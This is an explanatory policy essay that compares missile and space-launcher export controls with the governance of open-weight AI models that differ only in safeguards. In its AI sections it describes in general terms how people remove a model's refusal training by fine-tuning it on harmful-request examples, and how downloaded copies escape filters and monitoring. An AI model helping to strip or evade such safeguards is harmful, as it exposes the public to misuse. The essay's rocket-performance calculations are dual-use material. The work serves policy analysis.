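# Missile export controls as a precedent for governing AI models that differ only in safeguards

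## What launch vehicles, export controls and open-weight models are

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and on what terms. Much of the difficulty comes from things that have both peaceful and military uses. Sometimes the peaceful and military versions are separate products that share a few parts, so a rule can cover one without the other. In harder cases, the two versions do almost the same thing, but people want one and fear the other. Regulators must then either find a way to distinguish them or apply the same rule to both.

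A *space launch vehicle* is a rocket built to put satellites into orbit. A *ballistic missile* is a rocket that carries a weapon on a mostly unpowered path to a target on the ground. Both consist of stages, engines and a guidance system, and they differ mainly in what they carry and where it goes. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement of supplier states that has coordinated national export controls on rockets, drones and their parts since 1987. According to the MTCR, the technology in a launch vehicle is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile.

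Smaller, lighter satellites have created a market for small launchers. *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that many of the small launchers now in development may resemble ballistic missiles more closely than earlier launch vehicles did. A state that wants missiles could buy launch technology from a commercial supplier or hide its missile work inside a commercial space industry. It could also build a launcher to keep open the option of developing a missile later.

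The newer pair is an open-weight AI model and a copy of it with the safeguards removed. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Some people then strip out the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. The stripped copy runs on the same computers as the original and answers ordinary questions in much the same way, but the two respond differently when a user asks for help with, say, a cyberattack.

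A rule that forbids both versions blocks satellite launches and deprives researchers of a tool, while a rule that permits both lets the feared version spread. Regulators can avoid both harms by treating the versions differently, but only if the versions differ in a way that an official can check and the recipient cannot easily undo.

### Export licences and control lists

An *export licence* is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific recipient. The American system is a useful example because it covers rocket parts and recently began to cover AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs it under the Export Administration Regulations. Weapons on the State Department's munitions list fall under separate rules. BIS handles most other items, including purely civilian goods and *dual-use* items, which can be used for civilian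 purposes and also for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations, says that only "a relatively small percentage" of exports require a licence application, because many items are not on any list, need a licence only for a few countries, or qualify for an exception. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may proceed without a licence unless the regulations state a requirement. Five kinds of fact can trigger a requirement: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and conduct that supports a weapons project, such as financing or freight forwarding.

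A *control list* is a government's list of controlled items, each defined by a technical description. The American one, BIS's *Commerce Control List*, has ten categories with five product groups in each, and every entry has a code. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and its parts. An exporter finds the code that fits the item and reads the reason for control listed there, such as missile technology. The exporter then checks a chart of countries. If the chart marks that reason for the destination, the exporter needs a licence or an exception.

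The entries are long and technical, which BIS defends by saying that precise parameters let exporters determine for themselves how an item is classified, whereas vaguer criteria would leave them waiting for officials' interpretations. Much of the detail also comes from lists that several governments have adopted together, so competing firms in different countries face roughly the same rules. The missile regime's annex is one such list, and it covers both military and dual-use items, according to the MTCR's handbook to the annex (2017). The drawback of precision is that an item just below a threshold falls outside the entry.

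Under BIS's *Part 734*, sending an item abroad electronically counts as an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which US law treats as an export to that person's country. The regulations do not cover most software and technology once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, for example by posting it on an open website. They still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to run on a machine tool to make parts of certain firearms.

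### Capability rules and end-use rules

A *capability rule* controls an item because of what it can do, whatever its label or intended use. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), defined by the ability to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, is a capability rule that covers launch vehicles and ballistic missiles on the same terms. An official can apply such a rule using engineering figures, without assessing the buyer.

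An *end-use rule* controls an item because of who will use it or for what purpose. The American rule on rockets, *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), covers any item under BIS's authority, whether or not it is on the control list. Even ordinary steel tubing could need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a rocket project the rule covers. Such a rule is commonly called a "catch-all", the term used in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

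The provision has three limbs:

- The exporter knows that the item will serve the design, production, operation or repair of a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km, in or by a country on a US list of missile concern.
- The exporter knows that it will serve a rocket or drone of any range, anywhere in the world, for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The nuclear-weapons programmes of NATO's recognised nuclear powers are exempt.
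- The exporter knows that it will serve some rocket or drone in a listed country, but cannot find out the range or whether the purpose is a forbidden one.

For all three, "rocket systems" include ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets (research rockets that do not reach orbit). A buyer in a listed country therefore gains nothing by calling the project a space programme. Officials weigh each application separately and refuse it if the export would contribute materially to the spread of such rockets. They consider, among other things, the recipient country's rocket capabilities and objectives, its nonproliferation credentials and any assurances it has given.

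The 300 km figure is a capability threshold inside an end-use rule. The MTCR, conversely, adds an end-use rule to its range-and-payload threshold, with a strong presumption of denial for any missile that the exporting government judges to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

Combining capability rules with end-use rules makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A capability rule applies to harmless buyers too, and designers can avoid it by staying just below its threshold. An end-use rule can allow sales to harmless buyers, but it depends on what the exporter knows when the goods ship. Governments can change their plans later and will still have the hardware.

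### Weights, fine-tuning and derivative models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. Together they determine what output the model gives for an input. During training, the developer's computers set the weights by running through many examples and adjusting them a little each time. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

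*Fine-tuning* continues training a model's finished weights on additional data, usually far less than the original training used, to adapt the model to a task. Developers also use it to shape how a model responds to people. They train on demonstrations of good answers and on human ratings, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. *Refusal training* is the part of this work that trains a model to decline harmful requests.

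Refusal training alters the same numbers in the model file as every other kind of training, so the file has no separate refusal component that a developer could lock or an inspector could look for. It also leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still contain the explanation. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns some of it, but filtering a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone, and it can also make the model worse at useful tasks.

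A *derivative model* is a model made by modifying the weights of an existing one. Most derivatives are innocuous. People fine-tune open-weight models for legal drafting, medical notes or languages that the original handles badly. A copy with its refusal training removed is also a derivative, made by fine-tuning the model on examples in which harmful requests receive helpful answers until it gradually stops refusing. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, is closely related but falls outside the definition because it doesn't modify the first model's weights.

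A model's origin is not always obvious from its file. Bengio and colleagues report work on inferring a model's "heritage", meaning whether it is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another model. They also report that some modifications defeat the techniques for identifying models. A rule about derivatives would rely on methods still under development.

### Which safeguards travel with a download

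*Safeguards* here means refusal training and measures outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. The distinction between refusal training and the outside measures depends on where the weights are stored.

When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on computers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. The company can screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. It can also keep logs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If somebody finds a way around the model's refusals, the company can put in a fix for every user at once. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Two hosted products can also share one underlying model, as do Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the subjects of a US export control order in June 2026.

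People who download an open-weight model get the weights, including the effects of any refusal training, and can run them outside the developer's control. The developer can package a filter with the model, but users can delete it. Bengio and colleagues stress that release is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install an update. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can find another copy. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect as a release, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

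Open-weight models are also advanced enough for this to matter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

Neither capability rules nor end-use rules fit this pair of models well. Removing a model's refusals leaves its abilities roughly unchanged, so a capability rule that covers the stripped copy tends to cover the original too. An end-use rule depends on the exporter knowing something about the recipient, but a developer who posts weights publicly may know nothing about the people who download them.

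### Conversion cost

How useful it is to permit one version of an item and restrict another depends on the *conversion effort*, meaning the money, time and skill needed to turn the permitted version into the restricted one. If conversion takes a lot of effort, a government can let the permitted version circulate and concentrate on the restricted one, but if it takes very little, permitting one in effect permits both.

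A little notation helps. Suppose it costs *B* to build the restricted version from nothing, *p* to obtain the permitted version, and *C* to convert it. Someone who can get hold of the permitted version then faces a cost of

min(*B*, *p* + *C*)

and a ban on the restricted version alone achieves little when *p* + *C* is far below *B*. For a rocket all three terms may be large, and *C* can include a re-entry vehicle to bring the warhead down intact. For a leading open-weight model *B* is the hundreds of millions of dollars of training and *p* is close to zero. Nearly everything then turns on *C*.

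The formula is crude, because *C* is smaller for a state with an engineering corps than for a lone amateur, and many people who use open-weight models have neither the skill nor the motive to modify them. *C* also depends on how the model is designed. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards.

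The largest complication is that software can be copied. A country that converts a launch vehicle gets one missile, and must spend much of the same money and work again to make another. Once someone strips the refusals from a model and uploads the result, everyone else only has to find and download it. For software, the relevant measure is therefore probably how much money and work the conversion takes for the most capable person willing to share the result, which may be much less than it would take a typical user.

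The historical cases differ greatly in how hard it is to convert one member of a near-identical pair into the other, so that difficulty is worth tracking in each case. The two main questions are how governments regulated such pairs, especially launch vehicles and ballistic missiles, and how well their rules worked, and what that record implies for open-weight models whose refusal training someone has removed.

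## 1957 to 1989: space rockets and missiles built from the same parts

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) notes that the rocket that launched it was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile with a range above 5,500 km. The rocket, the R-7, had made its first test flight as a weapon only that May. Elleman's *Prelude to an ICBM?* describes how Soviet engineers converted a handful of prototypes from the missile trials into satellite launchers and lunar probes.

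Turning the weapon into a launcher took less than five months from the first flight. There is less evidence on how long it takes to turn a launcher into a long-range weapon, but most of it suggests years, even though the two share most of their parts.

### Part by part

Both kinds of rocket are stacks of *stages*, each with its own tanks and engine, which drop away once their propellant has run out. The physics behind staging appears in an annex to National Intelligence Estimate 95-19, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995). Leaving out gravity and air resistance, the speed a stage adds is

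*v* = *I* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

where *m*₀ is the mass at ignition, *m*₁ is the mass at burnout and *I* is the *specific impulse*, the momentum the engine gets out of each kilogram of propellant. Empty tanks add to *m*₁, so it pays to drop them. Nothing in the equation depends on whether the payload is a satellite or a warhead.

Adding a second stage lets a missile of the same weight carry the same warhead farther. Chow (1993), in *Emerging National Space Launch Programs*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, cites a calculation for a solid-fuelled missile weighing 8,850 kg. It carries a 500 kg warhead 675 km with one stage and 1,000 km with two. A country that has learned to separate stages on a space launcher can use that skill on a missile. Chow also lists engines, structure, guidance, and manufacturing and launch equipment as things that carry over.

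Space launchers and long-range missiles work best with somewhat different engines, as 38 North's *North Korea Launches Another Large Rocket* (2016) explains. A launcher climbs and then accelerates almost parallel to the ground, often on a weak upper-stage engine that burns for a long time. A missile with a range of 10,000 km sends its warhead more than 1,000 km up, and a weak engine wastes much of its thrust holding the rocket up against gravity. North Korea's Unha launcher would therefore lose roughly 800 km of range if flown as a missile. Engineers could fit a stronger engine, but they would then have to test a new rocket.

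Both rockets typically carry an inertial guidance system, which calculates the rocket's position from its measured accelerations. A missile needs different instructions and usually more accuracy. If a launcher releases its satellite slightly off course, the satellite's own motor can often correct the error, whereas most warheads fall unpowered once the rocket's engines stop. How much the need for accuracy hinders conversion depends on the target. The CIA thought an accuracy of tens of kilometres might be enough for a nuclear-armed ICBM. Chow added that a launcher's guidance could be poor by American standards and still be better than what many countries had, since the widely exported Soviet Scud missile missed by about 1,000 m at a range of 300 km.

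Both rockets also need a mechanism to release the payload. Time's *Missiles Away* points out that a missile must then turn the released section to face its target, or the section would enter the atmosphere roughly sideways.

The main missile part that a satellite launcher lacks is the re-entry vehicle, the warhead's heat-resistant shell. Analysts disagree about how big an obstacle it is. Elleman stresses that it takes special materials, which engineers have to prove in real flights. The CIA considered heat-shield information widely available and expected any country that could solve the other problems of building an ICBM to have "minimal difficulty" with a simple re-entry vehicle. They disagree partly because the CIA had in mind a large, blunt shell that slows down early and lands inaccurately, while Elleman was asking what an army would accept as ready for combat.

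Space rockets and missiles also differ in readiness, which is not a part that a control list could include. Launch crews prepare a space rocket over days or weeks and can wait for good weather. A missile crew may have little or no warning, so the missile has to work whatever the conditions, and only a long series of test flights can show that it will.

### Speed and propellant

A satellite in a circular orbit 300 km up travels at about 7.7 km per second. A missile needs less, and how much less depends on its range. On an airless, non-rotating Earth of radius *R*, the lowest launch speed that covers a ground distance *d* is

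*v* = 7.9 km/s × √(2*s* / (1 + *s*)), where *s* = sin(*d* / 2*R*)

This gives a speed of 1.7 km per second for a range of 300 km, 3.0 for 1,000 km, 6.1 for 5,500 km and 7.2 for 10,000 km. As the range approaches halfway round the planet, *s* approaches 1 and the missile's speed approaches that of an orbit at ground level. Real rockets need extra speed to make up for losses to air resistance and gravity. Even so, a rocket that reaches orbit far exceeds the speed needed for a range of 300 km, the threshold in the MTCR's Category I.

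A missile does not have to reach orbital speed, so the same rocket can carry a heavier load as a weapon. Wright (2009), in *An Analysis of North Korea's Unha-2 Launch Vehicle*, modelled the launcher, about which outsiders knew little, and found that it could put about 100 kg into orbit, or perhaps carry 500 kg some 9,000 km. Elleman later estimated a shorter range for its near-copy, the Unha-3. He judged the third stage too weak to push a moderately heavy warhead and estimated that a missile made from the first two stages could fly 5,000 to 6,000 km. The lower speed requirement therefore does not by itself determine how well a launcher would work as a missile, because designers size the upper stage for a light satellite and it may not suit a warhead.

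The two machines differ more sharply in their propellant. The liquids with the highest specific impulse are *cryogenic*, meaning they stay liquid only when extremely cold. Liquid oxygen boils at −183 °C and liquid hydrogen at −253 °C. A space agency can fill the tanks shortly before a scheduled launch, but an army that wants missiles standing ready for months, or moving around on trucks, can hardly use such liquids. Weapon designers therefore prefer *storable* liquids, which keep at ordinary temperatures, or solid propellant, which sits inside the motor ready to light. By 1995, according to the CIA, only space launchers still burned cryogenic fuel.

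Large solid motors tend to crack, and makers learn to prevent this mostly through years of practice. Solid motors are also hard to stop at the exact moment when the missile reaches the right speed. But a country that masters large solid motors for a space launcher has the motor technology it needs for a mobile missile.

Some officials concluded that liquid-engine technology was safe to export to space programmes. Chow disagreed, citing liquid-fuelled missiles already in service, including the Scud and China's CSS-2. But those missiles burn storable liquids, so they are not evidence that a cryogenic engine makes a useful weapon. That question came up again when India bought cryogenic engines from Russia. Chow's better argument about such engines was that even a rocket tied to a fixed, vulnerable pad could threaten a distant country if its owner meant to fire first.

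### From missile to launcher

The R-7 was a poor weapon but a very successful space launcher. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, and the Soviet military soon replaced it with missiles that were easier to deploy. Elleman puts the number deployed at no more than six, and 38 North's *Satellites, Warheads and Rockets* (2016) puts it at no more than ten. Launchers descended from the R-7 had flown more than 1,800 missions by the time Elleman wrote, and they were still in service in 2016.

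American engineers also turned several missiles into space rockets. The Redstone, a short-range missile descended from the German V-2, was the basis for the rocket that launched the first US satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. The Thor missile led to the Delta launchers, and the Atlas and Titan ICBMs kept their names when they became launchers. Few boosters began as space rockets, according to the textbook *Space Vehicle Design, Second Edition*. One exception was Vanguard, which launched a satellite in March 1958 and never became a missile.

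Turning a missile into a space launcher was the easier direction because a missile already meets the harder requirements. A space launcher needs no re-entry vehicle, can take two weeks to prepare and does not have to survive an attack. Governments had also paid for the engines and test flights out of military budgets. Reliability took longer. Chow counted 100 Atlas launches over seven and a half years before the launcher's cumulative success rate reached 75 per cent, although Titan reached that rate in four launches.

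China developed its space launchers and missiles together. Its DF-4 missile and CZ-1 launcher shared a first stage, and the CZ-1 orbited a satellite in April 1970. The DF-4 then went through two more rounds of flight trials and became ready for combat only in late 1980. Elleman thinks flights of a later launcher, the CZ-2, probably helped with technical problems in the DF-5 ICBM while the missile's own testing was stalled. But the DF-5 still needed a full set of military trials, and 38 North judges that running the programmes side by side did not shorten the missile work by much.

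### From launcher to missile: the SLV-3 and the Agni

On 22 May 1989 India tested the Agni, a two-stage missile that reportedly flew about 1,000 km. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a US research group, called it the first strategic missile derived from a civilian space programme. His article *India's Missiles* (1989), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, traced the missile's first-stage motor, heat shield and guidance system to India's space programme, and much of that programme to foreign help.

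The best-supported link between India's space rockets and its missiles is the first-stage motor. The solid-fuelled first stage of the SLV-3, India's first satellite launcher, held nine tonnes of propellant. The first stage of the Agni missile held the same amount, no other Indian booster held close to that much, and both Indian and foreign sources reported that the two stages were identical. The Agni's second stage came from the Prithvi, a liquid-fuelled missile. India had therefore built the Agni by adding a missile stage to a launcher's first stage, rather than by putting a warhead on a finished space rocket.

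Milhollin also claimed, more contentiously, that the SLV-3 was itself largely American. Its chief designer, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, spent four months training in the United States in 1963 and 1964 and visited the centres where NASA had conceived and was flying the Scout, a small, cheap satellite launcher. In 1965 Homi Bhabha, head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, asked NASA what an Indian version of the Scout would cost and whether the United States would help. NASA replied that transferring the technology was a matter for the State Department, but it sent India unclassified reports on the design. The finished SLV-3 closely matched the Scout. Both were 23 m long, had four similar solid-fuel stages and a simple guidance system that corrected the rocket's orientation but not its path, and could put 40 kg into low orbit.

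Milhollin called the two designs "virtually identical", and the Wisconsin Project's *Indian Missiles* used the stronger phrase "a carbon copy". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Space Aid to India* also traces the SLV-3's solid-fuel technology to the United States.

Indian officials, by contrast, described the Agni's heat shield as domestically developed, and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called the whole vehicle a research project and "not a weapons system". NASA officials said that American rocket aid to India had ended with the 1960s programme. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Indian engineers could have built the shield themselves with skills in composite materials that, by Milhollin's account, they had learned on the job in Stuttgart and Braunschweig.

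The launch record also suggests that India did not simply receive a rocket. India had the Scout reports in the mid-1960s but did not launch an SLV-3 until 1979, and Chow records only one success in the first three attempts. The SLV-3's likeness to the Scout is good evidence that India copied a layout, but the long delay suggests that India still had to do the harder part itself, which was learning to cast large motors and make the whole rocket work.

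The evidence that the Agni's guidance came from West Germany is weaker. From 1976 the West German aerospace agency taught Indian engineers to guide rockets, and the two countries' projects used the same family of microprocessor at about the same time. India never described the Agni's guidance system, so Milhollin inferred its origin from the fact that Indian engineers had studied only one suitable design. His general point that a system able to guide a satellite can guide a warhead is better supported. Similarly, the United States had used NASA's experience with an upper stage of the Titan II, which released several satellites in turn, to develop one that released several nuclear warheads.

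Milhollin also argued that no country had ever paid for long-range rockets just to explore space, so the SLV-3 must have had a military purpose from the start. Japan fits that view poorly, because it had a strong launcher programme and the CIA thought it unlikely to build ballistic missiles.

The Agni took years to develop, even though its first stage was already flying. India began its guided-missile programme in 1983, according to Indian Defence Review's *India's Strategic Missiles* (2007), and the Agni first flew in 1989. The Wisconsin Project's *India's Missiles and Rockets* lists a failure in May 1992 and another success in February 1994. It therefore took eleven years to reach the third flight of a medium- to intermediate-range missile. Money and politics may have slowed the work as much as engineering did, so the figure is a rough guide to the technical difficulty.

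Israel seems to have taken the more usual route, from missile to launcher. Outside analysts generally regard its Shavit launcher, which first orbited a satellite in 1988, as a development of the Jericho-2 missile. South Africa's RSA rockets, which could serve as missiles or launchers, drew on the same Israeli work. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, mentions the two countries' work on a medium-range rocket, a collaboration that ended under American pressure.

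### The 1995 estimate on buying a launcher

US intelligence agencies considered the conversion of space launchers into missiles in National Intelligence Estimate 95-19, a secret report for officials planning missile defences. They concluded that in the next 15 years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous 48 states or Canada, partly because they judged that a country that obtained a space launcher would face obstacles to converting it "roughly as challenging as those involved in an indigenous ICBM program".

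The declassified text, released in 2024, shows that this judgement was about a *purchased* launcher. The buyer would have to fit new guidance and a re-entry vehicle to a rocket it had not designed, probably without the maker's help, and would need to buy several to use up in tests. The buyer would save some time on engines, but the CIA doubted it would be significant.

But the same document lists converting a home-built launcher as a possible shortcut to an ICBM. It also says that India, Israel and Japan, all with successful space programmes, could develop ICBMs in as few as five years if they chose to. A government that read only the sentence about obstacles could easily underestimate the risk of selling launcher *technology*, as opposed to finished rockets.

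In Bowen's account, the estimate's main conclusion depended on several assumptions, including the conversion judgement and the assumption that countries with launchers would probably not sell them. Republican members of Congress, who wanted a national missile defence, accused the agencies of playing down the threat for political reasons, and the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* called the passage on launchers "surprising". Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) that the agencies had overstated their certainty. Bowen adds that the auditors objected to the agencies presenting assumptions as if they were judgements based on fact. He does not say whether the one about launchers was correct.

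An outside panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reviewed the estimate. In its report, the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), the panel found no political interference and concluded that the technical case was stronger than the agencies had made it look. Even a country that secretly obtained every component would have to make them work together, which the panel considered a major and slow task. Nearly every new missile had needed several years of flight tests, whichever country built it.

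In 1998 North Korea tried and failed to orbit a satellite with its Taepo Dong-1. The agencies' 1999 report, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, said that North Korea could convert that launcher into an ICBM with a light payload. This assessment is less reassuring than the 1995 passage but does not contradict it, because North Korea had assembled the rocket itself and knew how it worked.

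Analysts measure the effort of converting a launcher into a missile in time or test flights, and their estimates vary with what they count as a finished weapon. Elleman thinks a proven launcher would need at least half a dozen flights as a missile before it was ready for combat. Chow estimates that a country with a launcher programme would need between several months and five years to field missiles with ranges above 300 km. He supports the lower figure with the example of Iraq, which went from the first test of its 600 km al-Husayn to firing it in large numbers in seven months. But the al-Husayn was a modified single-stage Scud, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a country could turn a launcher into an ICBM.

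A government that wanted only to frighten an enemy might accept far less testing. The Gates panel thought a country might assemble something that looked like an ICBM, never test it, and rely on the doubt to deter the United States. But the panel could not imagine anyone putting a nuclear warhead, perhaps made from most of a country's bomb material, on a missile that had never flown.

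## 1987: a control rule based on range and payload

By the time the Agni flew in May 1989, the main supplier governments had already agreed on rules for selling rockets like it. The American effort began in late 1982, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), a history by a Pentagon official who helped negotiate the rules. Formal talks among five governments followed in 1983, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US research group. Canada and Japan joined later. The seven governments reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987.

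The regime consists of short Guidelines on how to decide licence applications and a long Annex of controlled items. It is not a treaty, and each member applies both documents through its own law. When the European Union revised its control list in November 2025, for instance, it worked from the MTCR Annex of March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The MTCR has no secretariat, and no member can veto another's exports. The White House (1987) presented the common list partly as a commercial bargain, since a supplier that refused a sale did not want one of the other six to make it.

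### One entry for launchers and missiles

The MTCR's founders put launch vehicles and missiles in the same entry. Item 1.A.1 of the regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers "complete rocket systems (including ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, and sounding rockets)" if they can carry 500 kg or more over a distance of 300 km or more. The MTCR's 1987 summary of the Annex already grouped these three kinds of rocket under the same two thresholds. A parallel entry applies those thresholds to drones and cruise missiles.

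The regime's founders chose both figures with nuclear weapons in mind. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, they took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km as the minimum distance for a strategic strike. The rule also covered civilian rockets and drones because they were "interchangeable" with missiles, as a witness told Congress about ten years later in testimony published by Iran Watch.

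Many manned aircraft can also carry 500 kg over 300 km, but the Guidelines exclude them. Range and payload therefore determine what is controlled only within a class of machines that the founders chose beforehand. The exclusion leaves another near-identical pair, a manned aircraft and the drone that engineers can convert it into. The Annex deals with this pair by controlling the conversion. The regime's most restricted category includes software specially designed or modified to connect the conversion equipment to the aircraft, or to fly the aircraft as a drone above the threshold. The aircraft itself stays outside the regime.

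### Category I and Category II

Category I consists of the Annex's first two items. Item 1 covers the complete systems, and Item 2 covers their major subsystems, including rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, large engines, guidance sets, mechanisms that steer the exhaust, and devices that arm and fire a warhead. Category II covers everything else in the Annex, including propellants, heat-resistant materials, navigation instruments, test stands, and complete rockets that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far.

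The subsystems have their own thresholds. A rocket engine falls into Category I when its total impulse, roughly its thrust multiplied by its burning time, reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds. A guidance set does so when it can land half of its payloads within 3.33 per cent of the range from the target, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km. This accuracy threshold is lenient, since the Scud typically missed by about 1 km at that range and so was roughly ten times as accurate as required.

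A system that contains a Category I part is itself Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate that part. Suppose a company builds a research rocket that is too weak to cross the threshold but uses a Category I motor. A buyer who could remove the motor and use it in something else would have obtained a Category I item, so the exporting government has to treat the whole rocket as Category I.

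The MTCR's Guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports "regardless of their purpose". The original 1987 Guidelines already had the presumption, and their Annex already listed launch vehicles, but they did not include the phrase "regardless of their purpose", which appears in the revised Guidelines of January 1993.

A government may still approve a Category I export on "rare occasions" if it obtains binding undertakings from the recipient's government and takes responsibility itself for ensuring that the item serves only its stated use. The recipient government promises to keep to that use, not to modify or copy the item without consent, and not to pass on the item, replicas or "derivatives". The supplying government's responsibility continues after delivery, whereas ordinary export licences put most of the burden on the exporter and the buyer.

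The Guidelines make no such exception for factories. Since 1987 they have barred all transfers of Category I production facilities "until further notice". The texts don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a buyer with its own rocket factory would not have to come back for more rockets. NTI describes the ban as covering production technology, but the Guidelines ban only the facilities outright. Design and production know-how gets as much scrutiny as the equipment it relates to. Members evidently found the term "production facility" unclear, because in 2009 they agreed to clarify it.

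Category II exports also need a licence, but governments have more room to approve them because most of the items have other uses. Officials assess each case individually, considering factors such as the recipient's missile and space programmes, the item's possible role in a delivery system, and any assurances about its use. The buyer's intentions matter a good deal at this stage, although they don't affect how the item is classified.

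### Three tests of fit

Many rocket parts have no simple performance figure that distinguishes them from ordinary parts. For these, the Annex relies on how closely a part fits its use in a rocket, and it defines three degrees of fit.

| Wording | When an item meets the test | Example in the Annex |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | It has no other function or use | Equipment that serves only a missile |
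| "Designed or modified" | Its makers gave it properties that suit the purpose, though it may have other uses | A coated pump designed for a missile that could also move corrosive fluids in a plant |
| "Usable in" or "capable of" | It suits the purpose, whether or not anyone configured it for that | A memory circuit built to military specifications that would work in a guidance system |

Wording can matter more than a threshold. Rocket stages are Category I if they are "usable in" a rocket above the threshold, so a stage built for a weather-satellite launcher counts if it would work in such a rocket, whatever its engineers intended. "Specially designed" is much narrower, since a single genuine second use takes an item outside it. The ban on production facilities, the regime's harshest rule, depends on this narrower test and so covers a fairly small set of things. A general-purpose machine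 tool in a rocket factory would probably escape the ban, although a separate Category II entry might still cover it.

Software is "modified" if someone has intentionally changed it so that its properties make it fit for a specified purpose. It may also be suitable for other purposes.

Some subsystems face looser controls because of what they were designed for. Heat shields for re-entry vehicles that carry non-weapon payloads may count as Category II, as may guidance sets for manned aircraft and for missiles with ranges below 300 km. So may small liquid-fuelled engines that satellites use to adjust their orbits, if their thrust is no more than 1 kilonewton. In each case the exporter must supply a statement of end use and export only quantities reasonable for that use. The Annex has no similar exception for complete launch vehicles or their stages.

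### Trading payload for range

A rocket flies farther with a lighter payload, so a manufacturer could advertise a heavy payload and a short range and appear to stay below the threshold. Governments therefore have to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review an application, an instruction already in the July 1994 Annex. The MTCR's handbook, which the US government wrote to help licensing officers, warns that a rocket's inherent capability may differ a lot from its maker's specifications.

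An invented example makes this concrete. Take a single-stage rocket with 3,300 kg of propellant and a dry mass (structure, tanks and engine) of 900 kg. Its specific impulse is 230 seconds. Engineers often quote specific impulse in seconds, and multiplying by gravity, *g* = 9.81 m/s², gives the momentum per kilogram of propellant, here about 2,256 m/s. Allow 700 m/s for losses to gravity and air resistance. The speed at burnout is then

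*v* = 2,256 × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁) − 700

where *m*₀ is the mass at ignition and *m*₁ the mass at burnout, both including the payload. Over short distances the curve of the Earth hardly matters, and the greatest range is about *v*² / *g*.

| Payload | Mass at ignition | Mass at burnout | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 5,200 kg | 1,900 kg | 1,570 m/s | about 250 km |
| 820 kg | 5,020 kg | 1,720 kg | 1,720 m/s | about 300 km |
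| 500 kg | 4,700 kg | 1,400 kg | 2,030 m/s | about 420 km |

The numbers describe a hypothetical rocket. It is Category I because it can carry 500 kg about 420 km, which is beyond the 300 km threshold, even though a seller could truthfully advertise it as carrying a tonne for 250 km. Its motor would be Category I even if the seller shipped it alone, because its total impulse of about 7.4 million newton-seconds is nearly seven times the threshold for engines.

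Space launchers can make the opposite trade, giving up range to carry more payload. The handbook's example is a launcher that its maker specifies for satellites lighter than 500 kg. A 300 km flight needs much less speed than reaching orbit, so the same rocket might carry more than 500 kg that far. India's SLV-3 could put only 40 kg into orbit, but its first stage held nine tonnes of propellant, nearly three times as much as the rocket in the example, so it would almost certainly have met the threshold of 500 kg over 300 km.

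An exporter also cannot get under the 500 kg threshold by weighing only the explosive or only the satellite, because the definition of payload covers more than that. For a ballistic missile with a separating re-entry vehicle, payload includes that vehicle, its guidance equipment, the weapon and any decoys. For a launcher, it includes the satellite, the adapter that holds it and any small motors that move the satellite to its final orbit. Mounts and release mechanisms for a missile's weapons also count if removing them would not weaken the vehicle's structure.

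### Limits that do not lower the classification

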